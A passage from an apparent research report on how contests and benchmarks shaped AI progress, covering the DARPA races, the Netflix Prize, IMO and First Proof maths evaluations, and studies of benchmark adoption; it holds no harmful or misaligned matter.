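The people who took part may have mattered more than the vehicles. DARPA official Brian Pierce says in Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation* that many of those now leading self-driving car development competed in the races. Thrun went on to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Chris Urmson, who had led the technical work on Boss, later ran the project. Google had already helped sponsor Stanford's cars.

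These careers show that the industry drew on the races for its leaders, but both men might have joined it anyway. They were already robotics researchers, and a company that wanted to build driverless cars would probably have looked for people like them. Still, the races showed companies whom to hire and gave entrants experience of building a complete vehicle.

DARPA's selection process offers a way to test this. In 2005 it visited 118 teams, scored them and chose 43, with more than 1,000 members in total, for the semifinal. Researchers could compare the later careers of people on teams that narrowly qualified with those of people on teams that narrowly missed. This would measure the effect of reaching the semifinal, but not the effect of entering the competition.

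### A million dollars for a tenth of a star

In October 2006, Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Its engineers had run out of ways to improve its own system, Cinematch, according to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024). Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, and over 40,000 teams from 186 countries took part.

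The contest scored predictions by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the real and predicted ratings. Suppose a customer gives three films 4, 2 and 5 stars, and a program predicts 3.5, 3 and 4. The errors are 0.5, −1 and 1, their squares average 0.75, and the RMSE is √0.75, or about 0.87. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of two stars adds as much to the total as four errors of one star.

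Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9514. The prize required a 10% reduction, to about 0.856, a difference of less than a tenth of a star.

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) describes how Netflix protected the test. Netflix held back some of each customer's most recent ratings, so programs had to predict later ratings from earlier ones. It scored each team's predictions in two halves, called quiz and test. The quiz score went on a public leaderboard, while the test score stayed private and decided the winner. Kaggle uses the same safeguard.

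One team beat Cinematch within six days. Netflix also gave annual progress prizes, and the scores that Rendle and colleagues list give these improvements:

| Award | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress prize, 2007 | 0.8712 | 8.43% | 8.43 points |
| Progress prize, 2008 | 0.8616 | 9.44% | 1.01 points |
| Grand prize, 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.09% | 0.65 points |

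About five-sixths of the total gain thus came in the first year. The time to victory depended as much on the target Netflix chose as on the pace of research. Somebody would have won in about a year if the target had been 8%, but with a target of 11% the contest might have gone on for many years or never produced a winner.

The quick start also suggests that a lack of data had been holding people back. Orr and Kang point out that outsiders could rarely get data on this scale in 2007, and that both the data and the money attracted researchers. Netflix might have got much of the first year's progress by publishing the ratings without a prize. The $1 million was probably more important in motivating the slow work of the next two years, which brought much smaller gains.

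### Matrix factorization and blending

The most useful method in the contest was matrix factorization. It treats the ratings as a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. Netflix's table had about 8.5 billion cells, of which customers had filled in only 1.2%. Contestants had to predict the ratings in some of the other cells.

Matrix factorization gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each number in the customer's list by the matching number in the film's list and adds the results to a typical rating. If the typical rating is 3.5, the film's numbers are 1.0 and −0.5, and the customer's are 0.8 and 0.4, the prediction is 3.5 + (1.0 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 4.1 stars.

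Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, although one might turn out to reflect how violent a film is. The program starts with arbitrary numbers, uses them to predict a known rating, and adjusts both lists slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for every known rating, many times over. A penalty for large numbers makes it less likely to memorise individual ratings.

Early entrants filled the empty cells with estimates before they factorized the table. A contestant known as Simon Funk did better by ignoring the empty cells, and many others then adopted his method. Funk's version had an error of 0.93 on practice data that Netflix supplied, which corresponds to about 0.923 on the quiz half. Other teams improved the same basic model until its error fell to 0.8985. Better tuning of one simple idea therefore cut the error by about 0.025, a quarter of the total improvement that won the prize.

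| Method | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic matrix factorization, best version | 0.8985 | 5.6% |
| Matrix factorization with timing and viewing choices | 0.8762 | 7.9% |
| Winning blend | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

The second row adds information about how ratings drift over time and which films each customer chose to rate. That choice is a clue to the customer's taste, whatever scores they gave.

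The rest of the gain came from blending, or combining the predictions of several models. Blending helps because the models' different mistakes partly cancel. Suppose k models each have an RMSE of 0.90, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.9. If the errors average zero, the RMSE of their average prediction is 0.90 × √((1 + 0.9(k − 1))/k). Two models reach 0.877 and a hundred reach 0.854. In this example, adding the second model improves the RMSE as much as adding the next 98.

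Real teams gave better models more weight. They also looked for models that made unusual mistakes, because these could improve a blend even if they were weak on their own. The gains from blending also encouraged rival teams to merge. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, combined several leading teams from the United States, Austria and Canada.

### Why Netflix left most of the blend on the shelf

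According to Orr and Kang, the winning entry combined 104 algorithms with a neural network. Netflix never used the full blend. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The leaderboard scored entries on accuracy and not on complexity, so teams had no reason to keep them simple, much as the economic theory of measured and unmeasured work predicts.

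Netflix did get something for its money. It adopted two of the simpler methods from the contest's first year, one of them matrix factorization. Adding more models to a blend brings quickly diminishing returns, so taking a couple of good ones and leaving the rest was sensible.

The business had also changed after Netflix introduced streaming in 2007. By 2009 the company could see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished. Orr and Kang argue that this made predicting star ratings less important than predicting what people would watch. The fixed target let teams measure three years of progress on the same scale, but it also kept them working on a problem that mattered less to Netflix each year.

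Netflix planned a second contest using customer data such as age and postcode. By then, two researchers at the University of Texas had shown that the first dataset was less anonymous than Netflix had thought. Someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings and their approximate dates could often find that customer's whole record, and the researchers identified some people by comparing the data with public film reviews. Customers sued in 2009, and the US Federal Trade Commission raised concerns. Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the second contest in March 2010.

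The case shows that public training data can put people's privacy at risk, a problem CASP and DARPA did not face because their contests did not rely on personal data. It also prevented anyone from finding out whether a second prize, on a task closer to Netflix's business, would have produced something more useful.

### Old methods on a dataset without a prize

Rendle and colleagues compared the Netflix Prize with research on MovieLens 10M, another set of film ratings. Researchers had used it as a shared benchmark for years, but with no prize and no referee. They ran their own tests, usually including the tests of older methods used for comparison.

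Over about five years, papers at leading conferences reported steady improvements on MovieLens. Rendle and colleagues then reran some of the old methods more carefully, including a Bayesian form of matrix factorization, which averages over many plausible sets of numbers instead of using just one.

| Method on MovieLens 10M | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorization, as later papers reported it | 0.8197 |
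| LLORMA, a new method from 2013 | 0.7815 |
| MRMA, the best published result, from 2017 | 0.7634 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization, rerun with care | 0.7633 |
| The same, with additions based on the Netflix Prize | 0.7485 |

In the published scores, newer methods had an error 0.056 lower than Bayesian matrix factorization, a large gain by the standards of the Netflix Prize. But the best of them did no better than the old method when it was run well. When the old method also used the timing and viewing information that Netflix contestants had learned to use, its error was 0.015 lower than that of the best newer method, a lead almost as large as the published progress from 2013 to 2017.

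Greater computing power does not seem to explain the result. Rendle and colleagues used lists of up to 512 numbers, but cutting them to 64 raised the error of ordinary matrix factorization only from 0.7720 to 0.7756. That is still below the 0.803 or higher that earlier papers had reported for the same method.

Statistical tests also failed to reveal that the setup was poor. The papers' margins of error were tiny because they measured only how much a result varied when researchers repeated the same setup.

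Rendle and colleagues blame the incentives. A Netflix contestant could win by improving an old method, so thousands of people tried to. An academic who gets a better score from an old method usually can't publish the result, and has little reason to spend weeks improving a rival's method. The prize made the record of progress more trustworthy in this respect, because a new method had to beat old ones that other people had tried hard to improve.

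Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also do better with more tuning, so the results do not prove that the old ones are superior. Few researchers could have tuned these methods as well as Koren, who gained part of his experience on the winning Netflix team.

The Netflix Prize and MovieLens both gave researchers a shared benchmark to focus on. They differed in their data, their referees and the number of people involved as well as in prize money, so the $1 million may not have been what mattered. A free contest with a hidden test set and a public leaderboard might have given researchers the same reason to improve old methods. Most research on recommendation systems does not use a standard benchmark like MovieLens, and Rendle and colleagues expect its results to be even less reliable than those on MovieLens.

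## Case record: the mathematical olympiad and the tests that followed it

DARPA and Netflix paid teams that had entered their contests. In olympiad mathematics, a fund offered $5 million for a gold-medal performance by an AI, but the laboratories that first achieved one never competed for the money, so their record can be compared with that of the entrants.

### Six problems and 42 points

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students under 20. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and students must prove their answers.

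The olympiad suits AI research because the problems are new each year, mathematicians grade the proofs, and hundreds of people attempt the same problems, so programs can be compared with humans. CASP has no human scores to allow that comparison.

The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows how much the problems vary in difficulty. The UK team came equal eighth out of 117 countries. All six members got full marks on problems 1 and 4, but together they scored only 8 points on problem 3, and one student got 7 of those.

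The score needed for a gold medal also changes from year to year. It was 35 in 2025, equal to five complete solutions, and 29 in 2026, which one UK student reached with four complete solutions and one more point.

The IMO is a poor test of weak programs because most adults would score close to zero, as would the AI of a few years ago. In 2020 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof-checking program Lean, told Quanta Magazine that if Lean took part that year, "we'd probably get a zero". A zero doesn't distinguish a program with a beginner's skill from one with no skill, so IMO scores show only the last part of AI's progress from beginner to expert.

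The earlier part is visible on easier tests. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on how long top human solvers need per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of school word problems; 1 minute for the MATH benchmark; 10 minutes for the AIME, a US qualifying exam; and 100 minutes for the IMO.

### From formal provers to general models

In September 2019, researchers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the olympiad. Under the published rules, the AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. This would prevent disputes about grading, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. When someone asked about a reward, de Moura jokingly promised "glory" and "7 digit salaries" (*IMO Grand Challenge*, 2019).

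Rute (2024) recalls in a forum discussion, *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, that the project "never went anywhere" but thinks it inspired the later efforts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard adds that its leader, Daniel Selsam, lost interest after deciding that informal methods, which use ordinary mathematical language, were the way forward.

Companies took up the goal. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model that wrote proofs in Lean and occasionally solved hard olympiad problems. The company said it hoped to motivate work towards the Grand Challenge. Meta AI (2022) also called top-level performance at the IMO a grand challenge when it announced its own prover.

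| Year | AI system | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | People translated the problems into formal language, and the programs ran for up to three days |
| 2025 | Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 35 each | Ordinary language and the students' time limit |
| 2026 | Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 each | Companies received the problems after the students' exam and had a deadline |

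The 2024 system was built for the task. According to Rute, AlphaProof used language models to guess answers and to suggest easier versions of a problem to solve first, then searched for a proof in Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) had two mathematicians, one of them the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, score the solutions by the IMO's rules.

A year later, both companies used language models that wrote proofs much as students do. The score rose by only one problem, which understates the progress because the models read the original questions and finished in hours instead of days. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that only about 10% of the human contestants reached gold.

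It is less clear how general these models were. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Wei as saying that OpenAI had not relied on a "narrow, task-specific methodology". A Google researcher told Axios that the company's model was very close to the main Gemini model (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). But Google had also trained it on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. Marcus complained in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither company had explained much about how its system worked.

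Models already available to the public also did fairly well on the 2025 problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking the best of four attempts, solved a problem of medium difficulty and got significant partial credit on two easier ones. The experimental models did not solve the hardest problem either, so the gap between them and the public models was smaller than the headlines suggested.

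In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores of 42, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four also scored 42.

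*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline's account of its own test, reports that a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, earned a gold-medal score of 30 with 12 cents' worth of computing. The IMO had become too easy to be a useful way of ranking the best models.

### The prize and the laboratories that ignored it

The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund backed by the trading firm XTX Markets, began in November 2023. It offers $5 million to the first AI that performs at gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition. Entrants must share their work publicly, which in the first progress round meant publishing their code, methods, data and model parameters.

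The smaller progress prizes are Kaggle contests with 50 hidden problems. In the first two rounds the answers were whole numbers, so a computer could score them. This made the task different from the IMO, where a correct answer without a proof may earn nothing. Most winners of the first round had their language models write Python programs to find the answers.

The team Numina won that round in 2024, beating more than 1,100 others and receiving $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. A team from the chipmaker Nvidia won $262,144 in the second round. In the third, the leading entry had scored 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025). A score of 47 would have earned about $1.6 million more.

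During the second round, the biggest gains came from models developed outside the contest. The top score had been 10 for weeks when a new open model called QwQ appeared in November 2024. Within days the top score reached 18, then 20. In January 2025 the organisers allowed another new model, DeepSeek-R1, and the top score rose from 25 to 27. Rute concluded that the normal research cycle of large laboratories contributed more to success than ideas specific to the contest.

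The second of these jumps is weak evidence by itself. If a program has an even chance on each of 50 problems, luck alone typically moves its score by about 3.5 points either way (√(50 × 0.5 × 0.5)). Contestants saw the same entry score 10 on one run and up to 15 on another. In the first round, one entrant finished in the top five by resubmitting another's published program unchanged, and declined the prize. But several teams seem to have improved when DeepSeek-R1 arrived, and the jump from 10 to 20 is much harder to explain by luck.

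The contest did have some benefits. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the company used data and techniques from its winning entry to train a model it then released. The rules also encouraged people to make good models run on limited hardware, which the IMO does not test.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not have won the grand prize without publishing models they wanted to keep private, much as inventors once had to choose between a patent and a Royal Society of Arts prize. The AIMO organisers may have accepted this, since they wanted an open model, not just an early one. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize launched a contest limited to a few fully open model families, with six IMO-style problems and proofs graded by experts (AIMO Prize, 2026).

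### Why laboratories trained on mathematics anyway

Mathematics problems with checkable answers are good training material. A laboratory can give a model a problem with a known answer, let it make 64 attempts and have a program check which are right. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. This is a form of reinforcement learning. No person has to read the attempts, so a laboratory can repeat the process on a huge number of problems.

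Formal proofs offer a similar advantage. Joseph Myers, who helped grade Google DeepMind's 2024 solutions, argued in the forum discussion that Lean turns mathematics into a game that AI can learn to play, with reliable feedback on every proof. Informal mathematics lacks that feedback, but there is far more of it to learn from.

The olympiad also let laboratories test their methods on work that is difficult to check. Wei stressed that IMO solutions are "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs". A company that can train a model to write good proofs may be able to use similar methods for other work that has no answer key.

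These reasons would have existed without the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize. The olympiad supplied decades of practice problems and a result the public would understand, and it probably influenced which abilities laboratories tested and announced. The best case for a larger effect is Google DeepMind's 2024 system, much of which was built to prove theorems in Lean. But general models overtook that approach within a year, so even if the challenge sped up the approach's development, it may have had little effect on the date of the first gold medal. Some of the work may have carried over, since Google trained its 2025 model on theorem-proving data.

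### A bet on olympiad gold

The early efforts prompted a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how smoothly AI would advance. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after an exchange in November 2021. They bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the IMO could win gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits and similar conditions. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

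They bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1), and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did (log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13). Yudkowsky objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be open source and stood by his forecast only for the technical capability. After the 2025 results, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed it.

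Christiano said the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in theorem proving had been low. He also said a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors mattered more than the steady growth of models.

Yudkowsky's forecast did not estimate how much anyone would spend on the olympiad, though he and Christiano did discuss spending on AI in general. Yudkowsky said a $10 trillion training run seemed more likely on Christiano's view of the future than on his own. Christiano did not expect a run that large before the world had to face the risks of advanced AI, but he assumed he considered billion-dollar runs much more likely than Yudkowsky did.

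A forecast like this depends on whether anyone will make a serious effort and whether that effort would succeed. A hypothetical forecaster who sees a 20% chance of a serious effort, and a 40% chance that it would succeed, should forecast 8%, ignoring the chance of success without one. If the forecaster learns that several rich companies will certainly make the effort, the forecast should rise to 40%, although the problems are no easier. Christiano may therefore have underestimated the effort more than he overestimated the difficulty.

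Other forecasters were also far too cautious. *OpenAI Solves Some Formal Math Olympiad Problems* reports that in early 2022 the community forecast on the website Metaculus for an AI winning IMO gold was December 2032, and the site's own weighted forecast was April 2035.

### First Proof: problems from unpublished research

By early 2026 some mathematicians wanted a test closer to their own work. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) called contest questions "an artificial domain". They collected ten questions from their own research whose answers they had found but not yet published. An AI could search the internet without restriction because the answers were not there.

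| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of the human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | 30 expert referees | 30 expert referees |
| Best system | No official score | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model by itself | No official score | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
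| Cost of the best system | Unknown | About $3,200 | $1,888 |
| Cost of OpenAI's model | Unknown | $117 | $36 |

The February batch was an experiment in how to run such a test. The organisers published the questions, posted encrypted answers and released the decryption key about a week later. Anybody could take part, and nobody checked how much people had helped the AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that companies' secret internal efforts did far better than their public models.

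For the June test, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore ran everything themselves and admitted only systems that used publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Of the large AI companies, only OpenAI agreed to the rules.

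The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times and has them check the work. ProofCouncil used the same model that OpenAI had entered as a standalone system, and could also consult models from Google and Anthropic. A technical fault left it without an answer to one of the ten problems, so its score may understate its ability.

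The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three of the four solved a geometry problem by adapting its author's proof of an earlier result, and one followed his paper almost line by line without citing it. On another problem, a system found a new approach that impressed the referees. But the referees often found that solutions explained the routine steps in detail and skipped over the hard ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result.

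Experts spent a lot of time grading the 39 solutions. According to Harvard FAS, Abouzaid considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings. A test like First Proof therefore takes much more work to repeat than one with numerical answers.

In October the organisers tested five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their base models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores.

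| System | Main base model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

This batch gave negative marks for bad solutions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and no answer earns 0, a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege declined five of the problems, so its three correct answers came from five attempts.

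The rise in the best score from June to October is uncertain evidence of progress. On a ten-problem test, a system with a 70% chance of solving each problem will often score anywhere from 6 to 8. The October problems may also have differed in difficulty from the June ones, though the longer page limit suggests that they were not easier. The fall in cost is clearer evidence, because OpenAI's model solved at least as many problems as before for less than a third of the price.

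The last few solutions were much more expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 for each problem it solved, while ProofCouncil solved two more for another $1,852, or $926 each. Harnesses don't guarantee an improvement, since MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model did by itself.

### What an olympiad score predicts

The most direct comparison between olympiad and research problems comes from Kimi K3. In Das's informal test it scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, the same as the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet First Proof (2026) reports that Humanize, the system built on Kimi K3, produced its solutions at a total cost of about $2,000 and that every one contained major errors. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025.

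Some of the failure may be due to the Humanize harness, and Das did not grade solutions under First Proof's conditions. Even so, a model with a perfect olympiad score in 2026 could solve none of the research problems or most of them. This is partly because the IMO is saturated, so two models can both score 42 even when one is far stronger.

IMO problems need only school-level techniques, while First Proof problems may depend on a large specialist literature. The person who wrote one June problem thought a strong graduate student in the right subfield would need two or three weeks to work out and write up the proof. First Proof has no human scores, so estimates like this are the only way to compare its results with human ability.

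Skill at solving olympiad problems may not carry over fully even to writing them. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026), a high-school student, accepts that AI has arguably solved the IMO but says it is still poor at writing good olympiad problems. The First Proof organisers also admit that they cannot test whether AI can find interesting questions or useful new definitions, which they consider at least as important as proving things.

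### How quickly the replacement tests filled up

AI went from 28 points at the IMO to a perfect score in two years. Scores rose faster on some of the harder tests. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished, expert-level problems with answers that a program can check. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and its successor, Fable 5, later reached 88% on a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5*. The best score on First Proof reached 9 out of 10 eight months after the first batch, and each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system.

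A newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. By September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had resolved two of them, and four other models had resolved none. The pre-release version's failed attempts cost about $550 each, roughly 150 times the cost per problem of running GPT-6 Astra on First Proof in October. Somebody had already found a fairly short proof of each First Proof problem, so those problems were known to be solvable. Many of the Erdős conjectures have no such proof, or may be false. Models may still resolve many more of them, since OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results on open problems in October.

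How quickly AI systems solve these tests depends partly on how organisers choose the problems. Before the June batch, problem authors tried their questions on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. About a month later, stronger systems with more time solved 6 or 7. Problems just beyond current models' abilities are likely to be solved soon, even if progress is steady.

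Chess shows how misleading this can be. Programs typically gained about 58 rating points a year, so they would have reached the top of a test covering only the 200 points above the best existing program in about three and a half years, compared with 49 years for the whole human range.

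## How benchmarks gather researchers: evidence from publications and dataset use

Chess, protein folding and the olympiad are famous cases, so they may be poor guides to what challenges, benchmarks and prizes usually do. Publication records cover thousands of more ordinary benchmarks and show which ones researchers took up and which methods they stopped writing about. Many of those benchmarks follow a pattern DARPA set with its speech recognition contests in the late 1980s.

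### DARPA's speech contests

For decades DARPA gave a few leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses 45 interviews and archival records to explain why that changed. Programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and a DARPA-commissioned history describes them judging it partly by how nervous speakers seemed when presenting it.

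Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, said it attracted funders in the same way as schemes for "turning water into gasoline", and most of the funding stopped until the mid-1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would immediately show what the agency's grants were producing. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate team would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

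Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's program followed hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another and how each sound tends to appear in the audio. Such a program scores a phrase by both how well the audio fits it and how common it is. If a recording fits "I scream" with probability 0.4 and "ice cream" with probability 0.3, but people say "ice cream" five times as often, the program outputs "ice cream".

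BBN won narrowly. The following year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who preferred theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Computers had also been too slow, and recordings too scarce, to train them well. The contest made people take an existing method seriously at about the time it became practical.

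The usual measure in these contests is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, misses or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A program that makes four such mistakes in a 20-word sentence has an error rate of 20%. Rosenfeld and colleagues reproduce a chart of the results with a separate falling curve for each task. The tasks need separate curves because a 10% error rate is much easier to achieve on sentences read aloud than on a noisy telephone call. Whenever organisers move to a harder task, the error rate jumps even if the programs are still improving.

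Within a few years, funders and researchers had set up similar evaluations in machine translation, information retrieval and question answering. The speech contests also led to the creation of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data.

Shared data had achieved less before DARPA added funding and a referee to judge results. In the early 1960s, Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and mailed copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. Orr and Kang describe one recognition method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy but which reached only 19.6% on Highleyman's characters. The practice was useful but did not take hold, and machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks lay dormant through the 1970s.

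### Which came first, the benchmark or the success

The statistician David Donoho links machine learning's successes to the common task framework. If the framework caused those successes, it should usually work when people apply it to a new problem, and success without it should be rare.

Both have exceptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which entrants tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did badly. Nobody knows whether more data would have helped or whether such outcomes are unpredictable, but the framework was not enough to produce good predictions. CASP's rules have not yet been enough for RNA either. AlphaGo, meanwhile, succeeded without a referee scoring rival entries on hidden data, although Go did provide a clear way to keep score.

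The opposite explanation is that people build benchmarks for problems on which researchers are already making progress. Benjamin Recht, replying to Donoho, compared machine learning to a giant genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. Speech recognition fits this explanation only in part. DARPA considered it a risky investment, but divided the problem into smaller tasks that looked attainable.

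The evidence of selection is clearer in medicine. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) describe their earlier study comparing what clinicians wanted AI to do with the benchmarks available. The most urgent requests included help with documentation and administration, for which there were no benchmarks.

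Donoho's claim is also partly circular, because success is hard to demonstrate without a benchmark. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that without standard evaluations nobody could have known how good the best speech recognisers were. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the framework helps researchers find and spread a workable method once that method and enough data exist.

### A few datasets in most of the papers

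Benchmarks clearly gather researchers. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly, using data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded which datasets their papers used. Their main sample covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The median across tasks in 2020 was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that coefficient, after a correction for small samples, if one dataset accounted for 70 uses and the others for 10 each. After adjusting for each task's size and age, the team estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language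 research.

The coefficient can rise even when the favourite dataset's share of use falls. If researchers in the invented task publish four more datasets and each is used once, the coefficient rises to 0.77, although the favourite's share falls from 70% to 67%. Some of the measured concentration may therefore come from a growing number of datasets that hardly anyone used.

*DataFinder* (2023), which describes a tool for recommending datasets, reports that in every field more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a dataset for self-driving cars. Koch and colleagues also traced where datasets came from. Of the roughly 400 institutions Koch mentioned in an interview with AIhub, twelve had created the datasets behind more than half of all uses.

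Researchers often borrow datasets made for other tasks. Borrowed datasets accounted for 71.9% of dataset use in the median computer vision task, compared with 27.4% in the median language task. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used test data made for that task. Borrowing saves researchers the work of building a dataset and makes results comparable, but progress on a borrowed dataset may be weak evidence of progress on the task a paper is about.

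### How many benchmarks catch on

Most benchmarks attract far less attention. Ott and colleagues examined 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, also from Papers With Code, and found that only 51% had results from three or more dates. About one in six (654) had enough record-breaking results to trace progress over time. Some of these used more than one scoring measure, so there were 1,079 progress curves in total.

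| Shape of the record over time | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

As with CASP, a flat stretch in a curve can mean that programs are failing or that scores have reached their ceiling. The curves do not show how much work went into each point, so a flat stretch can also mean that researchers have lost interest.

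Estimates of how fast AI improves that average progress across well-documented benchmarks cover only the minority that researchers chose to keep working on. The missing five-sixths may include problems that were solved immediately as well as problems that nobody could solve, so it isn't obvious whether the average overstates or understates the speed of progress.

Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones began in competitions, which is no clear difference, but a moderate benefit from competitions could easily go undetected in samples this small. A leaderboard may also be more a sign of a careful creator than a cause of popularity.

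Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the website had captured only about a third of those that set new records. Their sample contained 14 such papers, so the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to a half.

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) analysed about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks. Communities that combined several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on the problem were more likely to set new records. Repeated attempts would raise a group's chances even if it learned nothing from them. A team with a 5% chance of a record on each attempt has a 40% chance of at least one in ten attempts. The researchers warn against extending their results beyond the benchmarks they chose, all of which were already popular.

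### What happened to the other methods

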